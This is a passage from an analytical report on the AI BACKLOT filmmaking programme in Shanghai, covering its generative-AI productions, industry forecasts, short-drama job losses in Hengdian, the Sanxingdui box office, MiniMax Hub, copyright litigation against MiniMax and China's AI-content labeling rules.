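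The productions also provide considerable evidence against this conclusion. Wang and Li relied on approved pictures and line drawings, and Huang himself turned to filmed actors. He told the observers that AI's grasp of intuition was about as good as a kindergarten child's. The Paper adds that emotional expression suffers badly when a filmmaker has to break a feeling down into words. Words seem to have worked best for telling a model what should happen, while pictures and performances gave better control over appearance, position and timing.

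Precision is not always an advantage. Yu Baimei, one of the directors on the panel, advised Jiefang Daily's reporters to speak to AI instead of writing to it, because he thought loose spoken language gives it more room to make unexpected connections. This is reasonable advice for brainstorming with a language model, but loose language would work poorly for telling a video model where to place an object such as a table.

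### When to stop generating

On a film set, tired actors, fading light and the end of a location booking limit the number of takes. With AI, a team can always generate another version of a shot. The four teams disagreed about when to stop, according to The Paper. Some participants wanted to continue for as long as they had time, because the next version might be a pleasant surprise. Others preferred to stop at the first version that met their expectations. The observers concluded that deciding when to stop had become part of directing.

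A simple model shows how this decision depends on cost. Suppose each attempt at a shot gets a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the director can always keep the best version so far. If that version scored *b*, one more attempt improves on it by (100 − *b*)²/200 points on average.

At a score of 80, another attempt adds an average of two points, and at 90 it adds half a point. A director who thinks another attempt is worth its cost only if the expected gain is at least two points should stop at 80, which takes about five attempts on average. If half a point is enough, the director should continue to 90, which takes about ten. If attempts cost nothing, the director has no reason to stop before 100.

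MiniMax's free credits moved the teams in that direction, so their habits may not carry over to ordinary productions.

Deciding when to stop is also an older problem than the comparison with a film set suggests. Writers can always revise a scene, and editors can recut it. Directors of effects-heavy films have long had to approve shots that someone could still improve. AI extends the problem to scenes that a director would otherwise have filmed with a crew waiting.

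### The "AI director"

The observers called one new role the "AI director" and compared it to a cinematographer or an art director. This person would coordinate one specialized part of the production without replacing the film's director. The Paper describes the job as translating what the director, art department and cinematographer want into prompts and settings, then judging the results against what they asked for.

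Li Zheyan, Tri-Head's AI creator, warned that better models will soon replace people who know only the tools and techniques. He thinks the lasting skill is judging whether a generated result serves the characters, story and style.

None of the four teams was large enough to test this role. A two-person team has no separate camera and art departments whose requests need translating. At N.I., both members worked on the script and generated video, which is much closer to co-directing than to running a department.

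*AI越升级，为什么越需要影视人* (2026), a later article by the entertainment outlet 娱乐资本论, describes how makers of longer AI works are again dividing tasks among writers, directors, art designers, actors and AI agents. Longer works are harder to make partly because characters and emotions have to stay consistent for much longer. Another later report, Sixth Tone's *Inside the Chinese AI Studio Shrinking Short-Drama Crews to One*, describes systems that can write, storyboard, generate and revise short dramas. A coordinator would be useful on the longer works but not in a crew of one.

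### What film schools should teach

The observers wanted film schools to train people who keep a main craft but can also judge work in several others. They called such people "rooted", in contrast to all-rounders with no specialty. A cinematographer, for instance, might learn enough about costume and editing to notice when a generated picture will cause problems for either.

Yu and Li Zheyan were their main example. Both had some experience with conventional film and AI, but Yu was stronger in writing and research, and Li in turning that research into usable images. They could start on specific problems without first explaining their crafts to each other.

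This may be good advice, but the sample was biased in its favor. The finalists chose their own partners, and people who had something in common probably found it easier to pair up. The observers also work at a film school, so they have an interest in film training remaining valuable.

侯 (2026), in an essay reprinted in China Film News, similarly recommends that film schools keep cinematography, lighting, acting and film history as the foundation and add AI courses. The essay reports complaints from several schools that students spend too much effort on prompting and visual effects. Neither 侯 nor the summaries of the observers' report compare graduates from different kinds of course, so the shared recommendation is a professional opinion.

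### Whether people remain at the core

People clearly made important decisions in the productions. Wang and Li settled the mother's motive, Tri-Head gave up its ten-minute shot, and Lightcone went back to filming actors. The records can't show whether an AI creator working alone would have made worse films, because the format gave every team a filmmaker and a panel of experienced advisers.

The festival could have tested this fairly cheaply. Fourteen finalists did not make a film in the programme. The organizers could have given a few of the AI creators among them the same brief and credits, and a month to work, then asked viewers to judge all the films without knowing who had made them.

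The organizers had also settled on the conclusion before the observers published it. Four days before the premiere, the festival's slogan called the creator "the lead". In speeches at the premiere, Tong Ying said that technology empowers human creativity without replacing it, and Huang Jianxin said that human storytelling and judgment remain at the heart of film. Gong points out that the teams did not set out to prove that AI could replace filmmakers. AI BACKLOT was not designed to test the conclusion, though it may well be right.

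Other projects raise doubts about the narrower claim that a good AI film needs a trained filmmaker. *Bridging Creative Intent and Visual Quality* (Savytski, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIEF, a system that gives automatic feedback on a video while its human creator revises it over several rounds. High school and college students with no filmmaking experience used it to make videos from one to ten minutes long, the longest of which had a complicated plot. That film was longer than N.I.'s animation, although length does not indicate quality.

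深响 reported that "Zombie Scavenger", the three-minute film by a wedding photographer, had 100 million views. He had no professional background in film, though photographers know something about framing and light. He was also under contract to the company whose tool the article features.

People still directed these films, but the films suggest that the necessary judgment can come from outside the film profession and that software can supply some of the feedback the panel gave in Shanghai. They don't contradict the broader claim that someone has to decide what a film is about and whether it works, which is difficult to contradict because "core" could mean writing every line or merely approving the finished film. The observers' specific findings, such as that the panel caught a fault the team had missed, are more useful because other researchers can check whether they hold elsewhere.

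### The "world's first" claim and other studies

The press release calls the report the "world's first Industry Observation Report on AI-Film Hybrid Creation", but it was not the first study of how people make films with generative AI. More than a year earlier, *Generative AI for Film Creation* (2025) analyzed data from the MIT AI Film Hack, a hackathon that had collected hundreds of AI films over three years. The paper covered the artists' tools and concerns and included case studies of how they worked. The observers' approach of following pairs formed at a film festival through a whole production is more likely to be new, but the press release doesn't claim that.

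*Map2Video* (2025) includes a survey of 34 filmmakers who used AI video tools. Six used the tools to support a traditional process, while most made films entirely from AI-generated material and refined them in ordinary editing software. This supports the observers' emphasis on editing. But the filmmakers who worked this way also used AI for scripting, so the survey offers less support for a firm division between human scripts and AI-generated images.

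Eight respondents complained about the high cost of some tools, five about how hard certain tools were to learn, and four about keeping up with rapid changes. The first two problems were probably less serious at AI BACKLOT, where MiniMax provided credits and technical support.

In *The limits of disruption*, Narayan, Nairn and colleagues interviewed twelve visual-effects practitioners and analyzed 26 news articles from the first half of 2025. They found that public debate often overstates both how far AI replaces creative workers and how much AI material reaches the finished image. The finding about workers is close to the Shanghai observers' view, but the one about finished images concerns a different kind of production, since the AI BACKLOT teams put generated pictures directly into their films.

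Sönmez and Gülay, in *The New Threshold of Creative Labor*, interviewed eight cinema professionals in Türkiye and described a model of "Assisted Creativity under Resource Scarcity". The AI BACKLOT teams also used AI for work they had no crew to do, but they were not short of credits.

These studies give the observers' conclusion some support from outside the festival and its sponsor. Like that conclusion, though, they are weakened by relying heavily on professionals. People who work in film know best where the tools fail, but they also have a stake in believing that their own judgment is indispensable.

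*Designing with Cinematic Language* has a more useful sample for this question. Six of its ten participants were directors or other film practitioners with four to eight years of experience, and the other four were design students with no formal training in directing. All had used AI video tools for at least a year. Ten people are too few to measure how much film training helps. But if researchers gave two such groups the same brief and kept records like those at AI BACKLOT, they could see which decisions the training changes.

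## What filmmakers expected, and what has happened since

Filmmakers and executives at the festival mostly agreed that AI would change their industry, but they disagreed about when it would be good enough for cinemas and who would lose work. By early December 2026, events had tested some of their forecasts, most directly when a feature made entirely of AI-generated images opened across China.

### When AI belongs in a cinema

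Huang Jianxin, who initiated AI BACKLOT, took a middle position. Zhang Rui quotes him as saying of AI, "don't deify it, and don't be afraid of it". He argued that AI has problems and limits but is already here and changing fast, so filmmakers need to understand it. According to 第一财经, he said at a forum on June 12 that AI films might become a genre with their own aesthetics, because AI already handled legends and supernatural stories better than live action did.

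Yu Baimei, a director on the supervising panel, told Yicai that film companies should keep AI and cinema apart for two years, or audiences would accuse them of caring about costs and neglecting quality. Ge's English version, *AI Can Cut Costs and Open Doors for Young Creators*, is narrower. In it, Yu advises against replacing live action with AI films during that time. He thought AI would be ready for cinemas when nobody could tell it from filmed footage. He expected this to require world models, AI systems that learn how a scene behaves over time, including the effects of gravity, wind and air resistance.

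This is a stricter test than audiences apply to most effects or to any cartoon. It also partly conflicts with Yu's hopes for the technology. He told Ge that making "affordable alternatives" to ordinary films was pointless, and that the future might lie in images only AI could produce. Such images would still have to move convincingly, but viewers would not have to mistake them for filmed footage.

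The producer Ren Ning said AI was already fairly mature in animation but needed more time in live action. Ren told Yicai that effects teams were already saving money by using AI to build digital models and huge crowds.

Zhang Chiyu, another director on the panel, thought AI helped mainly before shooting, with concept designs and rough previews of scenes. In post-production, obstacles included the missing layered files, resolution and color. A typical MP4 file stores 256 levels of brightness for each of three colors, while professional camera files often store 1,024 or 4,096. If a colorist stretches the darkest quarter of the brightness range to fill the whole range, the MP4 has only 64 levels to cover it, and smooth shadows can break into bands.

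Zhang doubted that AI companies would hurry to fix this. He told Jiemian that the Chinese film market, at about 20 billion yuan, was too small to be their priority, and that ordinary users didn't care about layers or color formats.

Quji Xiaojiang ran the AI production center at Bona Film Group, a large Chinese studio, and was finishing an AI feature at the time. China Daily's *AI and the future of movies* (2026) quotes her as saying that a cinema screen is more than 8,000 times the size of a phone, so a good clip on a phone doesn't mean anyone could sit through two hours of it. She also complained that no company had built a model specifically for film.

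The figure of 8,000 exaggerates the visual difference, because people sit much farther from a cinema screen. A phone 15 centimetres wide, held sideways at 30 centimetres, fills about 28 degrees of a viewer's sight. A screen 14 metres wide, seen from 14 metres away, fills about 53 degrees. A picture 1,920 pixels wide therefore has about 68 pixels per degree on the phone and 36 in the cinema. Normal eyesight can distinguish roughly 60, so the same clip can still look sharp on a phone and soft on a big screen. More pixels won't solve the separate problem Quji raised about two hours of storytelling.

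Wang Changtian is chairman of Beijing Enlight Media, the main producer of *Ne Zha 2*, China's highest-grossing film. He expected AI to get more involved in basic entertainment, but he thought technology would be only one factor among many in a masterwork that combines many art forms. According to Caixin's *Studio Chief Behind Megahit ‘Ne Zha 2’ Lays Out AI’s Limits* (2026), he also said that AI could not fix the animation industry's fundamental bottlenecks.

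The actor Tony Leung Chiu-wai, president of the main competition jury, said AI "has no soul". He accepted that it could save a great deal of money. Zhang Kun (2026) reports in *Shanghai film festival explores AI in filmmaking, raises concerns on creativity* that Leung objected to AI because it works only within limits and reference material that people provide. Leung compared human and AI-generated performers to natural and artificial diamonds.

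The comparison supports a slightly different argument. Artificial diamonds are real diamonds, and most buyers can't tell them from natural ones by eye, so people who prefer natural diamonds care about where a stone came from. If viewers feel the same way about actors, better models won't change their minds, though they might if viewers care only about what they see on the screen.

### Fewer people, more chances

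Huang Lei, the director on team Lightcone, told Yicai that four people could now do a job that once needed 25. He also thought AI would help talented newcomers, who had rarely found anyone willing to risk hundreds of thousands of yuan on a first film. In his view, they could now show an investor a cheap sample and ask for five million yuan to make the full film.

The two views are compatible. If every production shrank from 25 people to four, the industry would need 6.25 times as many productions to employ as many people. Newcomers might benefit from smaller crews even as experienced crew members lost work. Bai Yicong, the founder of a television company, told Yicai that the people taking jobs from film workers would be newcomers used to working with AI.

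Samples had become common by June. Ren said that many young filmmakers attached one to their scripts, and Zhang Chiyu had seen AI videos at every recent pitching event he attended. A sample lets a producer see what a director has in mind, but it no longer makes an applicant stand out once everyone has one. No published figure shows how many newcomers have raised money this way.

### A quieter year in Hengdian

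The best figures on jobs come from short drama, especially in Hengdian, China's largest film and television production base. Caixin's *横店人聚散* (2026) reports that the actors' union there has registered 150,000 extras over the years. 央广网's radio report *AI微短剧占比达95%！从横店遇冷看产业变局* (2026) covers extras' pay. For *郑州与横店之间* (2026), the business writer 嗅态 visited producers in Hengdian and in Zhengzhou, another center of short drama. 远灼's article *从横店狂飙到好莱坞，短剧产业正在换一种活法* (2026) gives a figure for Los Angeles.

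| Measure | Before | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-drama crews shooting in Hengdian each week | Nearly 60 (October 2025) | About 20 (October) | Caixin |
| Day rate of the director Jiang Yichen | 5,000–6,000 yuan | 2,000–3,000 yuan | Yicai |
| Day pay for featured extras in Hengdian | Up to 600 yuan | 300 yuan | 央广网 |
| Day pay for some short-drama actors | 1,500 yuan | 800 yuan | 嗅态 |
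| Staff at the producer 德玉影视 | More than 200 | About 30 | 嗅态 |
| Short dramas starting each month in Los Angeles | 30 to 40 | About 8 | 远灼 |

Another widely repeated figure is less reliable. Yicai reports that Hengdian received 4,016 short-drama crews in 2025 and 1,499 by the end of May 2026, down by at least half from a year earlier. If so, at least 2,998 crews came in the first five months of 2025 and at most about 1,000 in the other seven, even though it was a boom year. The monthly average, based on the totals alone, fell by only about 10 percent, from 335 to 300. Caixin's weekly counts are better evidence of a steep decline because they compare the same month in both years.

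Some actors lost longer-term contracts too. 娱乐资本论's *短剧演员大撤退* (2026) reports that one leading company signed more than 200 actors in 2025 and had dropped over 100 of them by July. Some people found other work nearby, including young extras who took jobs playing characters in the theme parks. Hengdian also began charging tourists 388 yuan to act in a short drama of their own. Yicai reports that this service received up to 80 orders a day at the height of the October holiday, with five or six professional directors in charge, but demand fell when the tourists left.

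AI was a major cause of the decline, but there were others. Caixin also mentions lower investment in film and television, and an actor it interviewed said 2025 had been abnormally busy. According to 嗅态, the cost of a live-action short drama had risen from 200,000 yuan to as much as 1.5 million. Platforms cut what they paid for a popular one from 1–1.5 million yuan to 400,000–600,000. At those prices many producers would have lost money even without AI competitors, though the large supply of cheap AI dramas probably made it easier for platforms to pay less.

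央广网 had reported signs of recovery in June. Several companies had tried AI, found it was not as cheap as it seemed because they had to generate material repeatedly, and gone back to filming most of their material. An actor in Hengdian also said live-action work was picking up. Caixin's October count suggests any recovery was limited.

These figures all concern short drama, and a search found no comparable count of jobs in feature films. Feature films have different budgets and audiences, so the decline in Hengdian may not predict what will happen to their crews.

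### The market for AI dramas

The number of productions did grow. 嗅态 puts the number of vertical micro-dramas made and released in 2025 at about 40,000. A Caixin headline from November 2026 puts that year's releases at 550,000, more than 94 percent of them made with AI. If the counts are comparable, output rose almost fourteenfold, well above the 6.25 times in Huang Lei's example. Actors and camera crews still lost work because most of the new dramas didn't use them.

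Most of the new producers did not do well either. 远灼 reports that 221,900 AI dramas and AI comic dramas appeared on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in the first half of 2026, and only 2,886 of them (1.3 percent) reached 50 million plays. Tianjin Daily's *AI视听内容如何向精品化转弯* (2026) reports that the number of active contractors making AI comic dramas fell from 1,216 to 698 in the first quarter. The price of a minute of AI short drama had fallen from about 5,000 yuan to a few hundred.

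The online literature company Yuewen has signed more than 5,000 individual creators and studios, and each of its ten highest-earning one-person businesses makes over a million yuan a year, according to Tianjin Daily. A few performers have also moved into AI production. Du Guanru, a former actor, now directs AI remakes of live-action short dramas. Du told 娱乐资本论 that AI can't replace excellent actors but will probably replace ordinary ones.

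This only partly supports Huang Lei's hope. AI made it much cheaper for newcomers to start, but also for everyone else, and newcomers still had to find an audience.

### Better faces, and the move into finished pictures

In June short clips and 1080p files were still common limits, and Yu told Cover News that faces were not yet stable.

Later coverage describes the clearest progress in keeping characters consistent. Tianjin Daily says Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 lets a user attach several pictures or a few seconds of video to a character. The model uses them to keep the character's face, clothing texture and even voice steady from shot to shot. Another system, SenseTime's Seko 2.0, adds a memory component and kept characters about 98 percent visually consistent across ten episodes in early tests.

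The article doesn't define that percentage. If it meant that two shots in every hundred had a visible fault, a 100-minute film with an average shot of four seconds would contain 1,500 shots, about 30 of them faulty. An editor could replace that many, so this would be a great improvement on earlier tools. But keeping a face the same doesn't stop a grenade from appearing in two places, as one did in Tri-Head's film. Some of these features also predate the forecasts, since Kling 3.0 was already on the market when the four teams' costs were being compared with other films.

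DoNews's *首部AI院线电影票房遇冷，但字节、快手仍在冲击大银幕* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Kuaishou are trying to enter film production through higher-resolution output, professional studios and partnerships over film rights. None of this coverage gives a newer figure for the limit on clip length, which was the main obstacle to Tri-Head's ten-minute shot.

AI has moved beyond the early stages of production faster than Zhang Chiyu's description suggested, at least in television. Bai told a forum in the autumn that his company had planned 100 minutes of combined AI and live-action material for a new series and had already reached 550. He expected about 80 percent of the series to be made this way, compared with nearly 30 percent AI use on a project in April. His costs had fallen, but he said AI had not yet created any more value.

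Li Xinxin of team N.I. told Jiemian in June that the producers of some animated features were trying an all-AI process while keeping their conventional departments as insurance. Keeping those departments is sensible, but it reduces the expected saving.

### One viewer per screening

Quji's film, *Sanxingdui: Future Past* (三星堆：未来往事), opened on October 23. In the story, a powerful AI causes a global disaster, and an archaeologist discovers that patterns on ancient bronzes are a binary code that could stop it. The film runs 100 minutes, and AI generated all its pictures and some of its sound effects, according to Securities Times's *首部AI院线电影“遇冷”* (2026).

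A team of 70 to 80 people, far larger than a crew of four, spent more than two years and over 10 million yuan making it. They generated more than 1.2 million still images and divided the work among 17 departments, much like an ordinary production. Even with nothing spent on computing, 10 million yuan would have paid 75 full-time workers about 5,600 yuan a month each for 24 months. Many of them probably worked part time, or the budget left out some salaries.

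Quji estimated that the film would have cost 800 to 900 million yuan in live action. At that price Bona might never have made it, so AI may have added some jobs here as well as saving others.

DoNews reports that a new version of the model came out after the film had received its release permit, so the team went back and improved the pictures. Starting early on a two-year production can mean redoing work as the models improve, but waiting for better models delays the film.

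The opening was very weak. Yicai counted nearly 11,000 screenings scheduled for the first day. 刘 and 赵 (2026), in *国内首部AI院线电影首日票房31.8万，国内首部AI院线电影上映观众发声*, put the day's takings at 318,000 yuan, or about 29 yuan per screening. A viewer they interviewed had paid 30 yuan for a ticket, and at that price the film sold about one ticket per screening. After nine days it had taken 1.591 million yuan, less than a sixth of its reported cost, and accounted for 0.6 percent of cinema screenings.

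Despite these figures, 智东西's *首部！国产AI超写实电影上院线了* (2026) found mostly favorable comments from viewers on the ticketing app Maoyan. They praised the pictures and realistic characters but thought the voices still sounded artificial. These viewers may have been unusually interested in AI. The film professional Guan Yadi, quoted in Beijing Youth Daily's *AI电影的院线神话为何落空* (2026), criticized the lack of a finished script and the way shots and scenes seemed stuck together. TMTPost's *首部AI电影进院线* (2026) judged that the film had some value but was not good enough to make people forget the ticket price.

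The result is consistent with Quji's own warning about phone clips and long films. It is weaker support for Yu's prediction that audiences would reject AI pictures, because most people stayed away without having seen the film. Before it opened, fewer than 6,000 Maoyan users had marked it as one they wanted to see. A dull premise, poor marketing or the AI label could each have kept people at home, and it is impossible to tell from ticket sales which mattered most. Bona also said that box office was not its first goal and that it wanted to find a workable way to use AI in film production.

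An AI-generated animation, 团圆令, opened in Chinese cinemas in February, before *Sanxingdui*, which many reports called the first AI film to be shown there. The animation, about two pandas given to Taiwan, eventually took 15 million yuan, nearly ten times what *Sanxingdui* took in its first nine days. This fits Ren's view that animation was further along than live action. But 团圆令 took only 62,000 yuan on its first day, less than half a percent of its total. Such a late rise is unusual and may reflect group bookings, though 智东西 does not explain it.

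Wang's distinction between basic entertainment and major works has held up better than most of the forecasts, partly because it described something that was already happening. AI accounted for about 95 percent of new micro-dramas in the first quarter, months before he spoke. The two years in Yu's forecast do not end until June 2028.

Huang Jianxin expected AI films to become a separate genre, and that idea has gained some official recognition. In August the Hundred Flowers Awards, a major Chinese film prize, honored six AI works chosen from 2,038 entries. In September the Golden Rooster Awards announced an AI section for films in which AI generates at least half of the images. These categories are based on how the films are made rather than on the distinctive style Huang expected them to develop. *Sanxingdui*, which features ancient bronzes and a coming catastrophe, was close to the kind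 of story he thought AI would tell best, but the authorities registered it as an animation.

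## Copyright, disclosure and the sponsor's interests

MiniMax co-founded AI BACKLOT and supplied its tools and credits, so it had an interest in how the experiment turned out. It was also trying to sell a new product, MiniMax Hub.

### How MiniMax Hub works

People who make films with AI often write in one program, generate pictures in another and clips in a third, and move the files between them. According to Shanghai Observer, MiniMax learned from creators that this took up much of their time and that they now needed more than a better model.

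In Hub, the user talks to an agent, which then calls the models and works with files on the user's computer. MiniMax, whose website now calls the product MiniMax Design, describes the process in four steps:

1. The agent works out what the user wants to make.
2. It divides the job into smaller tasks.
3. Four specialized agents work on text, images, video and sound at the same time.
4. The program combines the results for editing and export.

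The agents can't do everything at once. If a clip must show an approved character, the video agent has to wait until the image agent has made her picture and someone has approved it.

Users can also save a method as a "Skill" and run it again. According to MiniMax, N.I. made Skills to prepare images in batches, and used Hub to research visual styles and edit footage. Skills suit repetitive work, such as cleaning up dozens of photographs, but are less useful for deciding which of 25 versions of a shot to keep.

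Hub launched before the June event. Product Hunt's *MiniMax*, a listing on a website for new software, gives the date as May 8, five days before production began. The teams could therefore have used Hub from the start, but some of their difficulties may have come from how new it was.

### What "core tool" means

MiniMax and Shanghai Observer both call Hub the teams' core tool. Shanghai Observer adds that the teams used it throughout, from script ideas, characters and storyboards to video, sound design and color.

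That can't be true of every team. N.I. skipped storyboards and enlarged its film to 4K with separate post-production software. Lightcone filmed actors and did its final sound mix by hand. The teams also often switched between video models.

Hub could still have been central to the work. It is a workspace meant to be used alongside professional programs, so a team could have organized its project there and used other tools for particular jobs. But then Hub's being the core tool is little evidence of whose models made the pictures. If a competitor's model generated most of the faces in "I Can", for example, the film mainly shows what that model can do.

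No published account gives the share of clips made with MiniMax's models or states whether Hub gave access to competitors' models. The production logs may contain this information. Without it, outsiders can't attribute either the good shots or the blurred ones to MiniMax's models.

### What the sponsor could influence

The free credits and technical support probably improved the films. Neither was improper, but a filmmaker who buys the same tools would probably get somewhat worse results from a month's work.

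On its page about the event, MiniMax chose to show work by Bicycle Kids, N.I. and Tri-Head but none by Lightcone. The reason may be ordinary, such as the actors' rights. The company puts attendance at nearly 2,000 industry guests, about twice Shanghai Observer's figure, though one source may have counted visits and the other individual visitors.

None of the accounts reports that MiniMax picked the finalists, told a team what to make or edited the observers' findings. The company also had a reason to want honest records. According to IT时代网, Yan Yijun, a MiniMax vice president, told the technology forum on June 12 that user feedback was the most important basis for improving the company's models.

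AI Backlot showed its failures openly, which partly addresses the concern about a conflict of interest, because a company that wanted only an advertisement would probably have shown four finished films. MiniMax's marketing head also discussed the weaknesses of video models with reporters.

But these weaknesses are common across the industry, and nobody tested MiniMax's models against a competitor's on the same shot. The difficulties also helped to sell Hub, because a program that organizes the work looks more useful when filmmaking with AI involves dozens of versions and a lot of file handling. The observers were not fully independent either, since they were connected to one of the teams. An additional team that chose and paid for its own tools would have been a better test of how much the sponsorship mattered.

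### The lawyers' advice

At the workshop on legal risks, the law firm JunHe advised creators to keep a record of the human contribution, use lawful tools, and settle contracts first. The lawyers explained the advice using Chinese and American cases, which Shanghai Observer does not name.

The leading Chinese case concerns a picture of a young woman that a plaintiff surnamed Li made with the image model Stable Diffusion. A blogger used it without permission to illustrate a poem. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected the picture, because Li had chosen and arranged the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted them after seeing earlier results. The court awarded Li 500 yuan.

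In a case it publicized in September 2025, the same court rejected a copyright claim over an AI-generated picture of a cat pendant. The claimant had no record of the original process and could only imitate it afterwards, which the court did not accept as proof.

The AI BACKLOT logs could therefore help the teams as well as researchers. Wang Ze and Li Xinxin could use their style tests, line drawings and rejected versions to show how they arrived at a picture. A list of 25 attempts with the same prompt would be weaker evidence, because rerunning it requires no new decision about the picture.

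American law gives less weight to prompts. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the only author of a picture, and the court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register it. The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute.

A January 2025 report by the Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still claim copyright in their own material if it remains perceptible in the output, and in how they select and arrange generated material.

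Under this approach, Hou Zuxin and Mark Wachholz could probably claim copyright in the editing of "The Fragments That Survived", but perhaps not in each generated picture. Someone might be free to copy the picture of the alley but not the whole film. Hou and Wachholz would have a better chance of protecting that picture in China. Lightcone is in a stronger position in the United States, because its filmed performances may still be perceptible after the AI model has redrawn them.

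### Lawful tools and early contracts

A person can own the copyright in a picture that infringes someone else's. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an AI image service liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court ordered the operator to pay 10,000 yuan and take steps to prevent such pictures, even though the operator had used another company's model.

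Training an AI model on works without permission is a separate risk. *AI 纠纷解决（二）* (2026), an article by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, warns that courts may well find that this infringes the right of reproduction, because the developer loads the works and stores them on servers.

A team of two can't inspect a model's training data, but it can choose a supplier that promises to cover legal claims, read the terms of use, and reject results that resemble a known character. The participants in AI BACKLOT had little choice of main supplier, and Hollywood studios were already suing that supplier.

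N.I. needed particular care because the models kept giving its characters Disney-like proportions. Copyright protects specific characters rather than general types, so a similar style of face is usually not an infringement. The resemblance also doesn't prove that MiniMax trained on Disney's films, because the internet is full of pictures in that style.

The Stable Diffusion case also shows why contracts matter. In its license, the model's developer claimed no rights in the output, which supported Li's claim to the picture. Another platform might reserve a right to reuse its customers' clips.

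Under China's Copyright Law, the producer owns the copyright in a film, while the writer, director and composer keep the right to be named and to be paid under their contracts. It is not obvious who the producer was at AI BACKLOT, where two people made each film to the festival's brief with MiniMax's credits.

A search found no published contracts from the programme, so it is unclear who may sell the films or whether MiniMax may train its models on the teams' prompts and discarded clips. Lightcone would have needed its actors' permission to redraw their faces, preferably before filming.

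### The studios' lawsuit

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California on September 16, 2025. In a joint statement quoted in Axios' *Disney, NBCU, WBD sue Chinese AI firm MiniMax* (2025), they said they would hold copyright violators accountable "wherever they may be based".

*AI Back in Court* (Kastner, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) separates the studios' claims about training from those about output. The studios allege that MiniMax copied their films without permission to train its model. They also allege that Hailuo AI produces pictures and videos of characters such as Darth Vader, Wonder Woman and the Minions. A court could accept either claim without the other. For example, copying a film for training might be unlawful even if the model never generated a recognizable character.

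The studios also accuse MiniMax of encouraging infringement. They say it advertised Hailuo AI with their characters, paid Instagram users to do the same, and sponsored tutorials on making clips such as one of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing. The company marketed the service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". According to the complaint, it continued after the studios sent a letter documenting the infringements and demanding that it stop.

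Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) quotes another allegation, that Hailuo AI's pictures often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds that went beyond the prompt. The model must have learned such details from something, but it could have been trailers, posters or fans' drawings as well as the films.

In December 2025 the judge threatened to dismiss the studios' copyright lawsuit because 90 days had passed since the filing. The studios explained that formally delivering the papers in China and Singapore could take eight to 24 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney, Warner Urge Judge Against Tossing AI-Copyright Lawsuit*.

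MiniMax denied the accusations that month, according to IIPLA's *MiniMax Denies Hollywood Copyright Claims Amid Hong Kong IPO Plans* (2025). Two defendants then asked the court to dismiss the case: Shanghai Xiyu Jizhi Technology, which does business as MiniMax, and Nanonoble, a Singapore company. On May 22, 2026, while the AI BACKLOT teams were making their films, Judge Blumenfeld refused. Loeb & Loeb summarize the arguments and the court's reasons:

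| Defendants' argument | Court's answer |
|---|---|
| American courts have no authority over them | Their application to register the MINIMAX trademark in the United States was enough at this stage |
| The studios had not adequately claimed copyright in the characters apart from the films | Copyright can cover distinctive characters within a work, and the complaint identified dozens |
| The claims about training and output were inadequate | The sample pictures and the alleged advertising made the claims plausible |

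A judge deciding such a request assumes the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The decision therefore does not establish that MiniMax trained on the studios' films or broke the law. The studios' lawyers generated the sample pictures themselves, and MiniMax can still challenge how they did it.

In June 2026 Kastner and colleagues wrote that the parties were moving toward discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. This could reveal more about the training data than anything published so far. In interim results published on August 26, MiniMax (2026) said some of its subsidiaries faced several intellectual-property cases, but did not name the studios' suit. It said it could not predict the outcome or the possible damages, and had set aside no money for the cases. A search up to early December found no later ruling or settlement.

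American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant deliberately infringes. The attachments to the complaint list about 500 registered films and television programmes, so the maximum would be about $75 million. MiniMax could pay that, since it had $931 million in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June. The studios have also asked for an injunction. An order limiting what Hailuo AI may generate or how MiniMax trains it could hurt the business more than paying damages would.

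Nothing in the accounts of the four films suggests that they contain the studios' characters. If MiniMax lost the case, the films would not automatically infringe copyright, but the teams might lose access to a tool they needed for later revisions.

Models from companies other than MiniMax also generate protected characters. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий* (2026) describes tests by VN.ai, a start-up that checks AI models for copyright problems. All 15 models tested produced a protected character at least once, even when the user had not named one.

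The same article reports that MiniMax's H3 model broke "brand safety" standards in 55 percent of tests in which it made a video from a picture. These standards cover problems such as putting a famous character in a violent scene, so the figure does not measure how often the model infringed copyright.

### China's labeling rules

China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels for viewers and hidden labels in a file's metadata. The hidden label records that the content is AI-generated and identifies the service that made it.

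A video needs a visible notice in its opening picture and another near the player. The national standard that accompanies the rules requires the opening notice to stay on screen for at least two seconds. Its letters must be at least 5 percent of the length of the picture's shorter side in height, or at least 54 pixels in a 1080p film.

The generation service normally adds both labels. It may leave the visible label off a clip if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labeling, but it must keep a record for at least six months. Anyone who posts AI-generated material online has to declare it and use the platform's labeling function. The rules also forbid maliciously removing, altering or hiding labels.

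Platforms check a video's metadata and, depending on the evidence, warn viewers that it is AI-generated, that it may be, or that the platform suspects it is. Li Xinxin told Jiemian that platforms needed all these warnings because much AI material could now pass for real.

If N.I. posted "The Bureau of Wishes" on a Chinese video platform, it would have to declare the film as AI-generated and make sure a notice appeared at the start. Lightcone would have to do the same for "I Can", even though it has real actors, because the rules set no minimum share of AI material. Editing software may drop the hidden labels when it exports a finished film, which makes the filmmakers' declaration more important.

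The rules are written for internet services, so they do not clearly cover a screening in a hotel ballroom or a cinema. The accounts of the premiere do not mention whether the four films carried labels. More specific guidance for cinema may follow. Gong Bo of the supervising panel said on June 12 that work on the national standards for AI in film was starting with labels and also covered training data and production quality.

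Viewers would learn from a general label that AI had helped to make "I Can", but not that the performances began with real people. They also wouldn't learn which parts of the alley in "The Fragments That Survived" came from an old photograph and which a model had added. The Golden Globes ask for more detail on their disclosure form, but a committee reads it, not the audience.

### Qiu Sheng's proposal

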